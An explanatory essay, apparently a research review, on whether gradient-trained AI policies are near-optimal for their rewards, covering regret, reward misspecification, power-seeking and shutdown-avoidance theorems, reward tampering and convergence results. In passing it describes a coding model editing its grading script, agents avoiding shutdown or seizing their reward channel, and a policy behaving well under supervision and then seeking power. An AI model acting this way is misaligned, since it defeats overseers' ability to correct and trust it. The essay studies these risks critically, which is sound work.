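# Do Gradient-Trained AI Policies Optimise Their Training Objectives?

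## What a trained policy can be optimal for

Engineers use some version of gradient descent to train almost all modern neural networks, including image classifiers, game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots. They pick a number that measures how badly a network is doing, calculate which small change to its internal settings would lower that number fastest, make the change, and repeat, often millions of times.

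Many of these systems choose moves, write code or answer people. Researchers often say that such a system "maximises reward" or "optimises its objective", and many arguments about the safety of advanced AI rely on that description. But the reward or objective is usually a proxy for what the designers want, such as the share of tests a program passes rather than whether the program works. If training reliably drives systems to the highest attainable score, any flaw in the proxy should show up in their behaviour. If training stops well short of that score, their behaviour also depends on where the network started, what it happened to try, and when the engineers stopped training. There is a related debate about whether natural selection, which shaped animals by how much they reproduced, is a useful precedent.

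A policy is optimal for some objective over some range of situations, and a lot of confusion comes from leaving out either the objective or the range.

### Policies, parameters and gradient steps

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action a system might take next, given what the system observes. In a maze, the observation might be the current position and the actions might be the four possible moves. For a chatbot, the observation is the conversation so far and the action is a reply. In modern systems the rule is a neural network, and its parameters (billions of numbers in a large language model) determine the probabilities for each observation. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $s$ when the parameters are $\theta$.

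The training loss is the number that gradient descent lowers. Its gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, and each step moves all the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction to the gradient. The calculation uses only the slope at the current parameters, so it never compares the current policy with the best possible one.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right action. The system acts, and a reward, which is just a number, scores what it did. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the version for language models down to a short loop. Draw some prompts, sample several responses to each from the model, have a person or a program mark every response good or bad, and adjust the parameters. For $M$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_M$ to a prompt $x$, the adjustment is

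$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{M}\,\big(Z_1 g_1 + Z_2 g_2 + \dots + Z_M g_M\big), \qquad \text{with } g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters, $g_i$ is the direction to move them to make response $y_i$ more likely, $Z_i$ is a weight that depends on the marks, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The formula increases a score, which is the same as decreasing its negative. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, $Z_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so each step makes the correct samples a little more probable. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, there is nothing to reinforce, however the formula is refined.

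### Return, regret and "near-optimal"

Reinforcement learning adds up the rewards a policy receives over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish. This sum, called the return, is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's (2024) book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, the discount is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With a discount of 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy defines an optimal policy as one that maximises expected return, averaged over a distribution of starting states.

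Regret measures the shortfall from that maximum. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ when situations come from the distribution $\Lambda$, and the regret is

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - V^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

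A policy is near-optimal for a reward $R$ and a distribution of environments $\Lambda$ when its regret is at most some small stated amount $\varepsilon$. People tend to leave out $R$ and $\Lambda$ in conversation, but the claim means little without them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese almost always lies in the top-left corner. If the cheese lies elsewhere in one training maze in a thousand, and returns run from 0 to 1, a policy that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese has a training regret of at most 0.001. In mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the same policy can have a regret close to 1 under the same reward, because $\Lambda$ has changed.

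There is a second catch, in the word "best". Abdel Sadek and colleagues take the maximum over all policies whatever. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, take it over the policies that a given network can represent, so a network too small for its task could have no regret in their sense and plenty in the wider one. (For their theory they assume that the network can represent an optimal policy, which makes the two definitions agree.)

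### From a wish to a behaviour

Designers start from something they want, say software that works or replies that are truthful. A reward that scored behaviour exactly as they want it scored would be the true reward. Nobody has it written down. Training uses a proxy reward instead, the training process turns the proxy into a loss, and gradient descent on the loss produces a behaviour:

intended goal → proxy reward → training loss → learned behaviour

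Something can go wrong at every arrow. An earlier DeepMind scheme, as Analytics India Magazine summarised it, distinguished what the designers want, the blueprint they build from and the resulting behaviour. It lacked the separate category that the loss needs.

Misspecification is the gap between the goal and the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true reward as $r^\star$ and the proxy as $\tilde r$, and counts the proxy as misspecified when it fails to preserve the ranking that $r^\star$ gives. Doubling every reward therefore doesn't make a proxy misspecified, but swapping the order of two replies does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the reward. Other pipelines replace the people with an AI judge.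 For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic checker that compares the final answer or runs unit tests, which are small programs that test a piece of code. Wang and colleagues point out that these checkers, which look safer because they don't depend on anyone's taste, are narrow enough that a guess with an invented derivation can receive as much reward as a sound proof.

Designers also adopt proxies when they could state the goal itself. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes the usual reason, which is that a true measure that gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else provides a learner with very little feedback, so practitioners substitute a more frequent reward. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A bonus leaves the ranking of policies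 unchanged if every state $s$ has a fixed number $\Phi(s)$ and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, because the agent then loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering it.

The next gap lies between the proxy and the loss, and it is easy to overlook. Standard RLHF does not maximise the proxy reward. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

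where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from it. A toy case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a question has one right answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0, and the reference policy gives the right one 1% of the time. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the best policy multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.25$ that factor is about 55, which lifts the odds from 1:99 to about 55:99, or a probability of 36%. So a policy that has optimised its loss perfectly still answers wrongly most of the time, and its regret under the proxy reward is 0.64. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same calculation gives 99.6%.

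GRPO, a popular training method for reasoning models, alters the objective in subtler ways. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes several. GRPO subtracts from each response's reward the average for the group of responses to the same prompt, then divides by the group's standard deviation. It clips the update, so that changing a response's probability beyond a set ratio brings no further gain in the objective, and it adds a KL penalty. Davis and Recht worked out the effect of standardising the rewards when responses are marked only right or wrong. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer to a question, REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on the average of $p$ over all questions. GRPO, in an idealised form, does so on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$, so a small gain in $p$ on a question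 the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same gain on a question it gets right half the time.

According to Davis and Recht, the transform does not change the best policy if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global maximum, because the best policy under every version of the objective then puts all its probability on correct answers. The transform could matter for a network that cannot get everything right, because it has to trade some questions against others. The KL penalty, by contrast, moves the maximum itself.

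The last gap is incomplete optimisation, which lies between the loss and the behaviour. Training stops before it minimises the loss, or settles at a point other than the minimum. Elliott and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in a small grid, and its policy improved in jumps. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed straight for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it went directly to the cheese wherever it was. Stopping the run in the middle would have left a policy that looked purposeful but still had substantial regret. Some theory deliberately leaves this gap out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a very capable agent as one that exactly maximises its proxy reward, so any failure in the model must come from the proxy.

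### Two routes into the same pit

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, has an example small enough to work through completely. The source is a single-author preprint about a teaching tool for undergraduates, and its learner is a lookup table with no neural network in it, so it is no evidence about how large models turn out. But anyone can check the values below by hand. (The training results do need the code, which Jueng released.)

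An agent starts in the top-left cell of a 5×5 grid. Reaching the goal in the bottom-right cell gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Each step before that gives a reward of −0.1. Two cells are walls, and two others, each four steps from the start, are pits that end the episode with a reward of −10. The discount factor is 0.95. For each of the four moves in each cell, the agent keeps an estimate of the return it can expect. After every move, it shifts that move's estimate slightly towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best move from the next cell. It picks a move at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the move with the highest estimate.

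The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps, seven that cost 0.1 and one that earns 10:

$$0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) = 6.983 - 0.603 = 6.380.$$

The route to the nearest pit takes four. If the pit pays $R$, it is worth

$$0.95^3 R - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) = 0.8574R - 0.2853.$$

With the default penalty, $R = -10$, the pit is worth −8.86, and the learner correctly goes to the goal. If $R$ is changed to 5, the pit is worth 4.00, still well below the goal's 6.38, so the best policy under the edited reward walks past the pit to the goal. At $R = 20$ the pit is worth 16.86, and the best policy goes into it. The two routes are worth the same when $0.8574R - 0.2853 = 6.380$, which gives $R = 7.774$.

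Jueng trained the learner in ten runs of 600 episodes at each setting. It ended in the pit in every run at both $R = 5$ and $R = 20$.

| Pit reward | Worth of goal route | Worth of pit route | Where the learner ends | Regret under the reward as written | Regret under the default reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (default) | 6.38 | −8.86 | goal | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | pit | 2.38 | 15.24 |
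| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | pit | 0 | 15.24 |

(The regrets assume that the agent takes a shortest route to wherever it ends up.)

The problem at +20 was the reward, which the learner optimised successfully. At +5 the reward looks odd but still favoured the goal, and the learner failed to discover this. The pit is close and ends the episode, so the agent kept falling in before it could reach the goal, and the goal's value rarely propagated back to the start. Every training episode at +5 ended in a pit. Jueng admits first misreading this case as reward hacking, the common term for earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

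The agent's path is the same in both cases, but they need different fixes. At +5, better exploration should lead the agent to the goal. At +20, it would only make the agent go to the pit more reliably, so the designers have to correct the reward.

The same grid can also show the effect of altering the objective. With the default rewards and the discount set to 0, the learner never solved the task in 600 episodes. The rewards were sound, but a discount of 0 makes the objective count only the next step, so all safe moves have the same value until the goal is one step away.

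How successful a policy appears also depends on which cells are checked. In a much longer test with the default rewards, the learner's preferred move was optimal in 98.5% of cells on average. The mistakes were in cells far from the start that it rarely visited, so an episode that begins in the usual corner would hardly reveal them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result about the onlooker's problem. They wanted to infer what humans want from what humans do, so they split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, well or badly. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same behaviour. A planner that perfectly maximises a reward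 also behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out these odd pairs, which are often among the simplest. An assumption about the planner would help, but observation alone cannot supply it.

Jueng could avoid this problem because the reward was written out and a computer could find the best policy exactly. The developers of a large language model know the reward they used, but nobody can compute the best possible policy to compare the model against.

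### Three claims that travel together

"The system optimises its reward" can mean that its policy scores near the maximum, or that the policy aims at its score and would still pursue it if scoring well and doing the task required different behaviour. People also take it to imply that the score measures what the designers wanted. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

The table that Jueng's learner built with the pit at +20 earns the maximum score, though that score is plainly not what anyone wanted from a task about reaching a goal. Yet the agent using this table does not aim at the score. If the table were frozen and the 20 points moved to another cell, the agent would still walk to the old pit, because the table holds only a preferred move for each position.

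A policy can aim only at its score and still score poorly. For example, a weak coding model might look for the grading script in every task and try to edit it, but usually just break the program. Its reward is for passing the tests, which is not the same as writing working software. Such a model would be a reward optimiser, a policy that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Whether training produces such policies is disputed.

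The learner with a discount of 0 is the remaining case. Its reward described the task correctly, but it never learned to do the task, and its policy is a lookup table of moves, which does not aim at a score.

The claims also need different evidence. Showing that a policy scores near the maximum requires calculating the maximum or at least bounding it. Finding out what the policy aims at requires observing it in situations where getting a high score and doing the task require different behaviour, and training may have contained very few of those. Finding out whether the score measures what was wanted requires judging the behaviour by some means other than the score.

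## Why arguments about AI risk assume near-optimal policies

Many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous assume that a trained system scores close to the maximum. People rarely write the argument out in full, but it usually has four steps:

1. Training favours policies that earn more reward.
2. A very capable trained system is therefore near-optimal for its reward.
3. For most reward functions, an optimal policy gains power over its surroundings or takes control of whatever delivers the reward.
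4. So very capable systems will tend to do one or the other.

Step 1 roughly describes reinforcement learning, and theorems support step 3. Step 2 connects the two, and without it the theorems would apply only to ideal agents that nobody has built.

Step 3 rests on the intuition that some things, such as money and staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an agent that turns the whole planet into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics reply that such stories project human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to clarify the dispute by studying optimal policies. An optimal policy is the solution to a maximisation problem, so its tendencies cannot come from human instincts.

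### The power-seeking theorem

Turner and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent always knows which state it is in. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best return available from state $s$ under reward $R$ with discount $\gamma$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for starting there, and the fraction in front keeps power bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger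 of two draws.

The follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), has the simplest worked example, a single choice in the arcade game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Let the three endings be worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability that various decision-makers avoid the ghost under each of the six possible orders.

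| Value of ghost, cherry, apple | Picks the best ending | Picks the worst ending | Picks at random among endings worth at least 3 | Picks any ending at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The optimal agent survives in four of the six arrangements. When death is the best ending, swapping its value with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best, so each arrangement that favours death corresponds to two that favour survival.

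The general theorem relies on the same kind of swap. It covers agents that maximise average reward over the long run, which amounts to a discount of 1. That average depends only on the state the agent ends up staying in, or the loop of states it keeps repeating. The theorem compares two sets of these long-run outcomes that meet a symmetry condition. Some swap of states must turn every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger one, and neither set may share states with any other outcome that could be best. Turner and colleagues prove that if you shuffle any reward function's values over the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

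Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, so if the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. For discount factors below 1, the result requires a stricter symmetry, in which the options available after one action include a copy of all those available after the other. The paper describes that condition as hard to satisfy.

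"Most" here means most shuffles, with each weighted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that designers don't pick rewards this way and usually try to specify a good one, so the theorem is best read as a default assumption about a reward function we know nothing about. They also warn that real tasks are often only partly observable and that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal.

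Even for a perfect agent, the optimal move is not always the one that gains the most power. In one of their counterexamples, going north keeps three end states within reach, while going north-east reaches only two of them, but sooner. With uniformly random rewards, north has a power of 3/4 and north-east 2/3. Yet north is optimal only a third of the time, because the longer route is worthwhile only if the third end state is the best. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the example as a warning against treating the theorem as a tautology.

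### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Turner and Tadepalli grant that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal, and they replace optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes $A$ to outcomes $B$ if, whenever a setting makes it favour $A$, some shuffle of that setting makes it favour $B$. If every such setting has $n$ shuffles that work, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the Pac-Man choice, $n$ is 2.

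The table shows how little the result depends on optimality. An agent that picks the worst ending also survives in four arrangements out of six, and one that picks an ending at random survives two-thirds of the time whatever the values. The agent that accepts any ending worth at least 3 is a satisficer, and it comes closest to the idea of a policy that is merely good enough. It favours survival in two arrangements and is indifferent in the other four. (A caption in the paper puts the share at two-thirds for all the procedures it tabulates, but the satisficer's figures don't match that. The theorem still holds, because ties count for neither side.)

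The result is general enough to cover an agent that picks endings at random. Such an agent "tends to seek power" because of the number of endings on each side, not because of anything it wants. The result also depends on whether the procedure is retargetable over moves or over final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with five possible moves at the start, and suppose that only going down keeps the player alive. A procedure that is retargetable over moves will usually choose one of the other four and die, whereas one that is retargetable over final outcomes will usually go down, because surviving leads to far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over moves less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

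Whether a training method is retargetable over outcomes depends partly on how well it explores. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so rewards placed beyond it cannot affect what it learns. Go-Explore, a later method that solved the game, should be much more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly speculate that this holds generally, so that more impressive training methods will produce power-seeking agents under most settings of the reward. Their speculation relies on a further guess that different rewards instil different internal goals.

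By then Turner also rejected the most direct use of the 2019 theorem, which requires treating a trained system's reward function as its goal. A footnote in the 2022 paper cites an essay in which Turner argues that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network pursues reward in new situations. If Turner is right, step 2 can fail no matter how capable the system is.

### Shutdown under a learned goal

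Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that a trained agent may not pursue its training reward. They assume that it learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that everything the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. They call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. One of their examples is CoinRun, a platform game with the same ambiguity as the mouse's mazes. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

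Suppose the agent enters a new situation where one of its actions shuts it down. If it cannot return from there to any state it saw in training, shuffling the rewards of the new states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data. Take a goal under which shutdown is best, and swap shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit. The agent can collect shutdown's reward only once but the other state's many times, so after the swap it prefers to stay on. With $n$ suitable states, Krakovna and Kramar conclude that a share $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

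A state is suitable if the agent's discounted visits to it can add up to more than 1. If the agent can reach a state in $k$ steps and then stay there, the sum is $\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. Such a state can be at most 22 steps away with a discount factor of 0.9, and at most 459 with a discount factor of 0.99, so agents that discount the future less have more suitable states.

The authors list their simplifying assumptions openly:

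- the agent learns a goal;
- that goal is a random draw from the compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- rewards are never negative;
- the discount is high;
- no training state is reachable from the new one.

The random draw matters most because it implies that training has no influence on what the agent values in new states. The paper's own CoinRun example suggests otherwise, since the agent carried a simple habit over to the altered levels, whereas a random draw could have sent it anywhere. So $n/(n+1)$ is a proportion of goals, and trained networks might avoid shutdown much more or much less often than that.

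Krakovna and Kramar still assume in their proof that the agent picks the best action for its learned goal in a situation it has never practised, though they no longer assume that the agent is optimal for the training reward.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related argument without a theorem. It describes a policy with broad goals that its designers did not intend. While the policy expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it behaves well and earns high reward, which reinforces the goals that led it to behave well. After deployment, it seeks power more directly. The policy would seek power because of its unintended goals, even if the training reward did not favour power.

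### Taking over the reward

The other half of step 3 is that an optimal agent might interfere with its own reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that must learn its goal from observation. Suppose its designers send it a large reward whenever the world is in a state they like. Everything the agent sees is then consistent with two hypotheses, that its goal is the state of the world or that its goal is the sending of the reward itself. For a chess program, these goals might be winning games and having a high number in a particular memory cell. No observation can rule out the second hypothesis, because every reward that arrives has been sent by somebody or something.

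The agent can test the two by interfering with the reward once and seeing what happens. To get from there to lasting interference, Cohen and colleagues use six numbered assumptions, which in plain language are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. When planning under uncertainty, it weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
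3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the goal is the reward signal itself.
4. Testing one hypothesis against the other is cheap, whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules some feat out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in any game that it is possible to win.

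Cohen and colleagues support the first assumption with the example of an agent treating a depressed patient. The agent could hardly outperform a human therapist if it were worse at guessing the cause of the depression. The last assumption covers the case where people try to take back control of the reward.

Several of the assumptions are about competence and can reasonably be expected to become more plausible as systems improve. The third instead concerns which of two goals a system is inclined to learn when both fit equally well. A system that has only encountered chessboards might never consider the memory cell, but one that works in the wider world and has a detailed model of computers is more likely to. The second assumption also requires a system that plans deliberately, and a network may earn plenty of reward through learned behaviour without planning experiments on its own reward.

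Cohen and colleagues discuss designs that might avoid the problem. One is a myopic agent, which optimises only for near-term reward. It gives up a larger share of that reward when it experiments, which undermines the fourth assumption. Another is the quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the top 5% of options instead of taking the best. But Turner and Tadepalli prove that a quantiliser still tends to favour the larger set of outcomes if it starts from a list in which every outcome is equally likely. Any protection therefore depends on starting from a list of mostly safe behaviour, such as things people ordinarily do.

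### How small the shortfall must be

Suppose that, for some reward, the best policy gains power and earns 10, and the best policy that gains no power earns 9.8. If "near-optimal" means within 3% of the maximum, any policy that earns at least 9.7 qualifies. Both of these policies do, so a system could be near-optimal in this sense whether or not it gains power. If "near-optimal" means within 1%, only policies that gain power qualify.

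In general, let

$$\Delta = \max_{\text{gains power}} V(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\text{gains none}} V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. If a policy's regret is less than $\Delta$, it must gain power. If the tolerance is $\Delta$ or more, at least one harmless policy counts as near-optimal. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.2, or 2% of the maximum.

A policy might also gain power only some of the time. If it does so with probability $p$, its return is at most $10p + 9.8(1-p)$, so its regret is at least $0.2(1-p)$. A policy with a regret of 0.1 must therefore gain power at least half the time.

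The requirement becomes much stricter if chances to gain power are as rare in training as the mazes with the cheese away from the corner. If they occur in one episode in a thousand, always passing them up adds only 0.0002 to the average regret per episode. Regret would have to fall below 0.002% of the maximum to rule out a policy that does this. If no training episode offers such a chance, a policy can have zero regret in training and do anything when one first comes.

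How large is $\Delta$ likely to be? Under the random rewards of the theorem, it is often large. Take the Pac-Man choice again, and let each ending be worth an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The probability that the best surviving ending beats death by more than $\varepsilon$ is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} - \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^3.$$

This is 67% with no tolerance, 64% with a tolerance of 0.03 and 57% with a tolerance of 0.1. With a hundred surviving endings instead of two, it would still be 96% at a tolerance of 0.03. So a small shortfall hardly weakens the theorem for randomly chosen rewards.

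When designers write the reward, $\Delta$ depends on the task. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. A policy that writes a passing program on an ordinary laptop gets the same reward as one that seizes a data centre first, so $\Delta$ is zero, or negative if seizing the data centre risks failure. If the reward is a company's profit over ten years, extra resources might keep increasing it, and $\Delta$ could be large.

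Limited ability can also reverse the prediction. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a choice in which going left leads to two end states and going right leads to three. Two of the three on the right each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number, so a real agent would almost certainly never find them. If the end states have independent, uniformly random rewards, an optimal agent goes right 60% of the time, consistent with the theorem for optimal policies. An agent that knows only the three end states it can find goes left two-thirds of the time.

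### The best case for reasoning from the optimum

Defenders of the argument can give up step 2 and still have a serious case. An AI doesn't need to be near-optimal to outperform people, who are far from optimal but still accumulate money and resist being locked up. Safety depends on whether the system is better than people at getting what it pursues, and whether more power would help it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem supports part of this case, because it shows that agents well short of optimal can also tend to seek power.

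Defenders can also argue that the optimum is the best guide available, because nobody can observe a system that doesn't exist yet, but people can often work out which behaviour would score best. Turner and colleagues reason similarly when they say that the field aims to bring learned policies closer to optimality and that they expect their main conclusions to generalise. A chess player can predict that a strong engine will take an undefended queen without knowing how the engine works, because leaving the queen would be a serious mistake. It is much harder to predict which of two nearly equal moves the engine will choose. Similarly, the optimum is a good guide to capable systems only when $\Delta$ is large compared with their likely regret.

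*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a compatible view. It argues that a version of instrumental convergence is true but questions how much anyone can predict from it. In many situations, no relevant notion of power ranks one of the agent's options above another, so knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that predictions are more likely to succeed if agents will have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. (It does not try to defend the whole case that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.) One would also expect $\Delta$ to be largest when agents have such opportunities, at least for goals that always benefit from more resources.

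This claim is narrower than the four-step argument. It covers systems whose goals keep benefiting from more power and that are competent enough to notice a large opportunity and take it. A high training score is some evidence of competence, but much weaker evidence that the system has such a goal. If training never offered such an opportunity, we cannot tell from the score what the system would do with one.

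## What convergence theorems guarantee

Step 2 of the argument about power-seeking was that a very capable trained system is near-optimal for its reward. Mathematicians have proved that several reinforcement learning methods reach the optimum under certain conditions, and these theorems are the most general support for step 2. But training large networks breaks most of those conditions. The main obstacle appears even in the smallest possible case, where the agent makes one choice and the episode ends.

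### How hard the gradient pushes

Suppose there is a single state, and action $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. A softmax policy keeps one parameter $\theta_i$ for each action and converts the parameters into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The average reward is $J = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. Raising $\theta_i$ makes action $i$ more likely, at a rate of $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, and makes every other action $j$ less likely, at a rate of $\pi_i\pi_j$. Multiplying each of these changes by the reward for that action and adding them up gives

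$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i r_i - \pi_i\sum_j \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

This is the push that gradient ascent gives to action $i$. It is positive if the action is better than the policy's current average. It is also proportional to $\pi_i$, so an action that the policy hardly ever takes gets hardly any push, however good it is. (Biologists use an equation with the same right-hand side for how each type's share of a population changes.)

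If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.5 and the better one has a probability of 0.5, the average reward is 0.75 and the gradient is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If the better action's probability is only 0.01, the average is 0.505 and the gradient is 0.01 × 0.495, or about 0.005. That is about 25 times smaller, although the policy has far more to gain. At a probability of 0.99 the gradient is again about 0.005, because there is almost nothing left to gain. So a small gradient can mean that the policy is almost perfect or that it is almost as bad as possible.

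The weak push makes learning slow. With a small step size $\eta$, a policy that starts with a probability of 0.01 on the better action takes about $108/\eta$ steps to reach 0.5, and it spends about $95/\eta$ of them getting from 0.01 to 0.1. In this example, going from a small probability $p$ to $1-\varepsilon$ takes roughly $(1/p + 1/\varepsilon)/\eta$ steps. If the better action starts at one in a million, that is at least $10^6/\eta$ steps.

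All of this assumes that the algorithm has the exact gradient. In practice it estimates the gradient from samples, and 100 samples miss an action of probability 0.01 about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). When they miss the better action, plain REINFORCE makes the worse one more likely, because it earned a reward of 0.5. The estimated gradient for the better action is then about −0.005, as large as the true gradient but with the wrong sign. Methods that first subtract the batch's average reward avoid this error, because a batch of identical rewards then changes nothing, but they still learn nothing about the better action from that batch.

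### Methods that provably reach the optimum

The oldest guarantees are for methods that estimate how good each state is. If the rewards and the workings of the environment are known, value iteration starts from any guess $V(s)$ about the best return from each state, and repeatedly applies

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With a discount of 0.95, 90 sweeps reduce the error to below 1% of what it was, and with a discount of 0.99 it takes 459.

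Q-learning, the method in Jueng's grid, does not require a model of the environment. According to the standard theorem, its table of estimates converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). The theorem does not limit how long this takes, and Jueng's learner was still walking into the pit worth 5 when its training ended.

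Policy gradient methods were harder to analyse. The average return is not a concave function of the softmax parameters, so gradient ascent might in principle stop at a lesser peak. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that under certain conditions it does not. With many states, the push on action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a).$$

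Here $d(s)$ is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends in $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of $a$, or how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in $s$. A gradient step does little to reinforce a good action if the policy rarely takes it or rarely visits the state where it is useful.

Agarwal and colleagues showed that the return from every state converges to the best possible return if:

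- the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state;
- the algorithm uses exact gradients;
- training episodes have some chance of starting in every state;
- the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, for rewards between 0 and 1.

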